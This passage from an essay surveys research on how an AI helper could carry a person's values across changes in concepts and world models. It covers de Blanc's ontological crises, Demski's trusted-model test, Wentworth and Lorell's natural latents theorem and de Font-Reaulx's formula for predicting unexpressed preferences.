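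Armstrong expects a person's other preferences to help settle what a concept covers. Some people who object to genetic modification object to the technique, and would accept the same plant if a farmer had bred it by selection. Others distrust any attempt to optimise food that far. Armstrong would also give less weight to judgements about extreme cases, such as what people would owe to a conscious plant, which might no longer count as a plant in the usual sense. Giving these judgements less weight reduces the damage from a bad guess about what a concept covers, but doesn't improve the guess.

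### Carrying a goal into a new model

A person's model of the world can also change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its "ontology", and this problem an ontological crisis.

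His proposal is to translate each state $s'$ of the new model into states $s$ of the old one, with probabilities $\phi(s\mid s')$, and to give it the average of their utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

To find $\phi$, a program also looks for a translation in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's result there, and translating that result back should give nearly the right answer. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

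De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program. The last column shows what the same translation would do for an agent that wanted to stand on the third square.

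| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over to the new model as one would hope. The second shows a limit of the method. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, and which one the agent should want depends on why it wanted the old one. The method picks the fourth square whatever the agent's reasons were, because it uses only the structure of the two models. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret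 their own values when their view of the world changes.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, doubts that translation is the right aim. His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose a helper understands these problems and their links in detail, and so has no variable called "depression" in his model. Demski thinks the helper shouldn't fall back on the cruder model, and certainly shouldn't try to convince people that their depression is gone. There may also be no good translation, in which case Demski would rather the helper noticed this than acted on the least bad one.

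Demski proposes judging the helper from the point of view of the person who wants help. For example, she may believe that a psychiatrist can tell how depressed she is better than she can, meaning that in her own model of the world his estimates are closer to the truth than hers. His estimates have to match the true state of her mood as she conceives of it, so persuading her to agree with him would not make them more accurate. Demski wants AI systems to pursue people's values using models that those people would likewise consider more accurate than their own judgement.

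Demski's test deals well with depression, because the person doesn't need to understand the expert's model. But the result depends heavily on whom she trusts. If the woman who cares about her ancestors' ghosts believes that a medium can sense their moods, the medium would pass the test.

Wentworth's example involves preferences about ghosts, which a helper might seem free to ignore if ghosts don't exist. Demski makes the example harder by imagining a woman whose whole morality, including her reasons for being honest and hard-working, rests on pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. An observer might be able to predict how she would react if she learned that the ghosts didn't exist. But she might not trust that reaction, and might want time and help to work out what she should care about instead. An observer who treated her first reaction as her real preference would be ignoring this wish.

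One reader of Demski's discussion found such a case contrived, because few of a person's values depend on ghosts and the rest would not change. Another thought a simpler case already showed the difficulty. Someone who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in or because she likes the smell, so it isn't obvious that a helper should leave the incense unlit if there are no ghosts.

### Concepts that different models must share

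Translation would be safer if some concepts were sure to have a counterpart in any good model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some are. They consider two people who each explain a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with a latent variable of their own. Both people give the same probabilities to what they might observe, and in each person's model $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. The theorem concerns latent variables $\Lambda$ that also satisfy a condition called redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

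$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. It can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about the details of a distant portion.

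The theorem is that the first person's variable can always be worked out from any variable the second person uses if and only if the first person's is a natural latent. Given the second person's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, but $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the second person's variable fixes $\Lambda$. For the converse, the second person can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as the latent variable, so the first person's variable must be computable from each, which is the redundancy condition.

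The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether the majority were heads or tails, and then flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

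For the friend on the video call, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose she is happy half the time, and her smile and tone of voice each match her mood nine times out of ten, independently. Either sign alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her mood. The theorem then guarantees only that another person's model leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about her mood, out of a possible 1. Pooling many observations can help, as Wentworth and Lorell note for rolls of a die, so a mood that lasted for months might come close to being a natural latent even though today's mood does not.

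Even a perfect natural latent may not capture what a person wants. Suppose the woman's attic and cellar both creak on some nights and are silent on others. She thinks they creak when the ghosts are restless, and her neighbour thinks they creak when the wind is strong. If they agree about how often this happens, and the details of the creaks upstairs and downstairs are otherwise unrelated, then whether the ghosts are restless and whether the wind is strong are both natural latents, and each can be worked out from the other. Under the theorem, "the ghosts are restless" translates to "the wind is strong". A helper who relied on this translation would fix the loose boards to keep the wind out, but the woman would still want her ancestors to be at peace.

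Wentworth and Lorell's more modest claim, meant for practical use, is that people who want to understand one another can look for natural latents and name them, though they still have to find out which word refers to which latent. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. As evidence that different minds often share concepts anyway, they mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that separately trained neural networks develop similar representations. A critic replies that today's AI systems all learn from photographs, text and code that people have produced, so similar training data could explain their similar representations.

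The first version of the theorem had a weaker guarantee because it allowed a latent variable to contain random noise unrelated to the observations. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that such variables can be ignored without loss, because wherever a noisy natural latent exists, a comparable one without noise does too. Their proof had a fatal flaw, according to an update to the online post of *Natural Latents*. A new proof, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, appeared in August 2026, and a comment on it explains that a stronger version fails if the noiseless variable has to mediate exactly as well as the noisy one. The theorem about translation doesn't depend on this result, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another proof of its central step.

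### Predicting preferences that nobody has shown

Even a helper who knew what all of a person's concepts referred to would have seen her express only a few of her preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but his behaviour has never shown this because it has never happened. Statistics about other people can fill some of these gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy. They are less useful for very personal situations, and they can't help with events that have never happened to anyone.

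De Font-Reaulx's solution is that people value most things for what they lead to, so an observer can calculate new values from old ones. He is confident that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because he probably wants to stay healthy. If $r(o)$ is what an outcome $o$ is worth in itself, and it affects the chances of other outcomes $x_i$, a simple version of his formula amounts to

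$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid \neg o)\big].$$

Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccine is then worth 1.5 to her. If someone invents a nasal spray that she would expect to cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, an observer can predict that it would be worth 1 to her, although she has never heard of it. The observer couldn't make this prediction from a utility function that only listed numbers for the vaccine and for flu, because it wouldn't record that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu.

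The argument is convincing for outcomes that would damage many things people are known to care about. It explains why anyone can predict that other people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx also claims that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the calculations behind the argument. That claim is too strong, because researchers dispute whether the brain represents economic value at all, and there is evidence that people also act on habits and cravings.

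The formula can't supply the values it starts from. As with the woman and her umbrella, Miriam's vaccination shows only the product of how much she minds flu and how much she thinks the vaccine helps. If she cares about strangers for their own sake, that is a separate $r$, which an observer can't calculate from her concern for her friends. He can guess that she resembles other people who say they care about strangers, but then he is relying on the kind of statistics the formula was supposed to replace.

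De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an observer should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as valuing smoking because one thinks it is harmless. The formula at least lets the observer recalculate these values with corrected beliefs. For the man who avoids the alley, replacing his estimate of a one-in-eight chance of attack with zero raises the alley's value from 1 to 4. For the woman who lights incense, the recalculation removes any value that came from pleasing the ghosts and keeps any that came from the smell. But if she has always said that she is honest for her ancestors' sake, removing the ancestors from her model makes honesty worth nothing to her. She would probably reject that answer, but her old model contains no other reason for honesty that could be used to calculate a better one.
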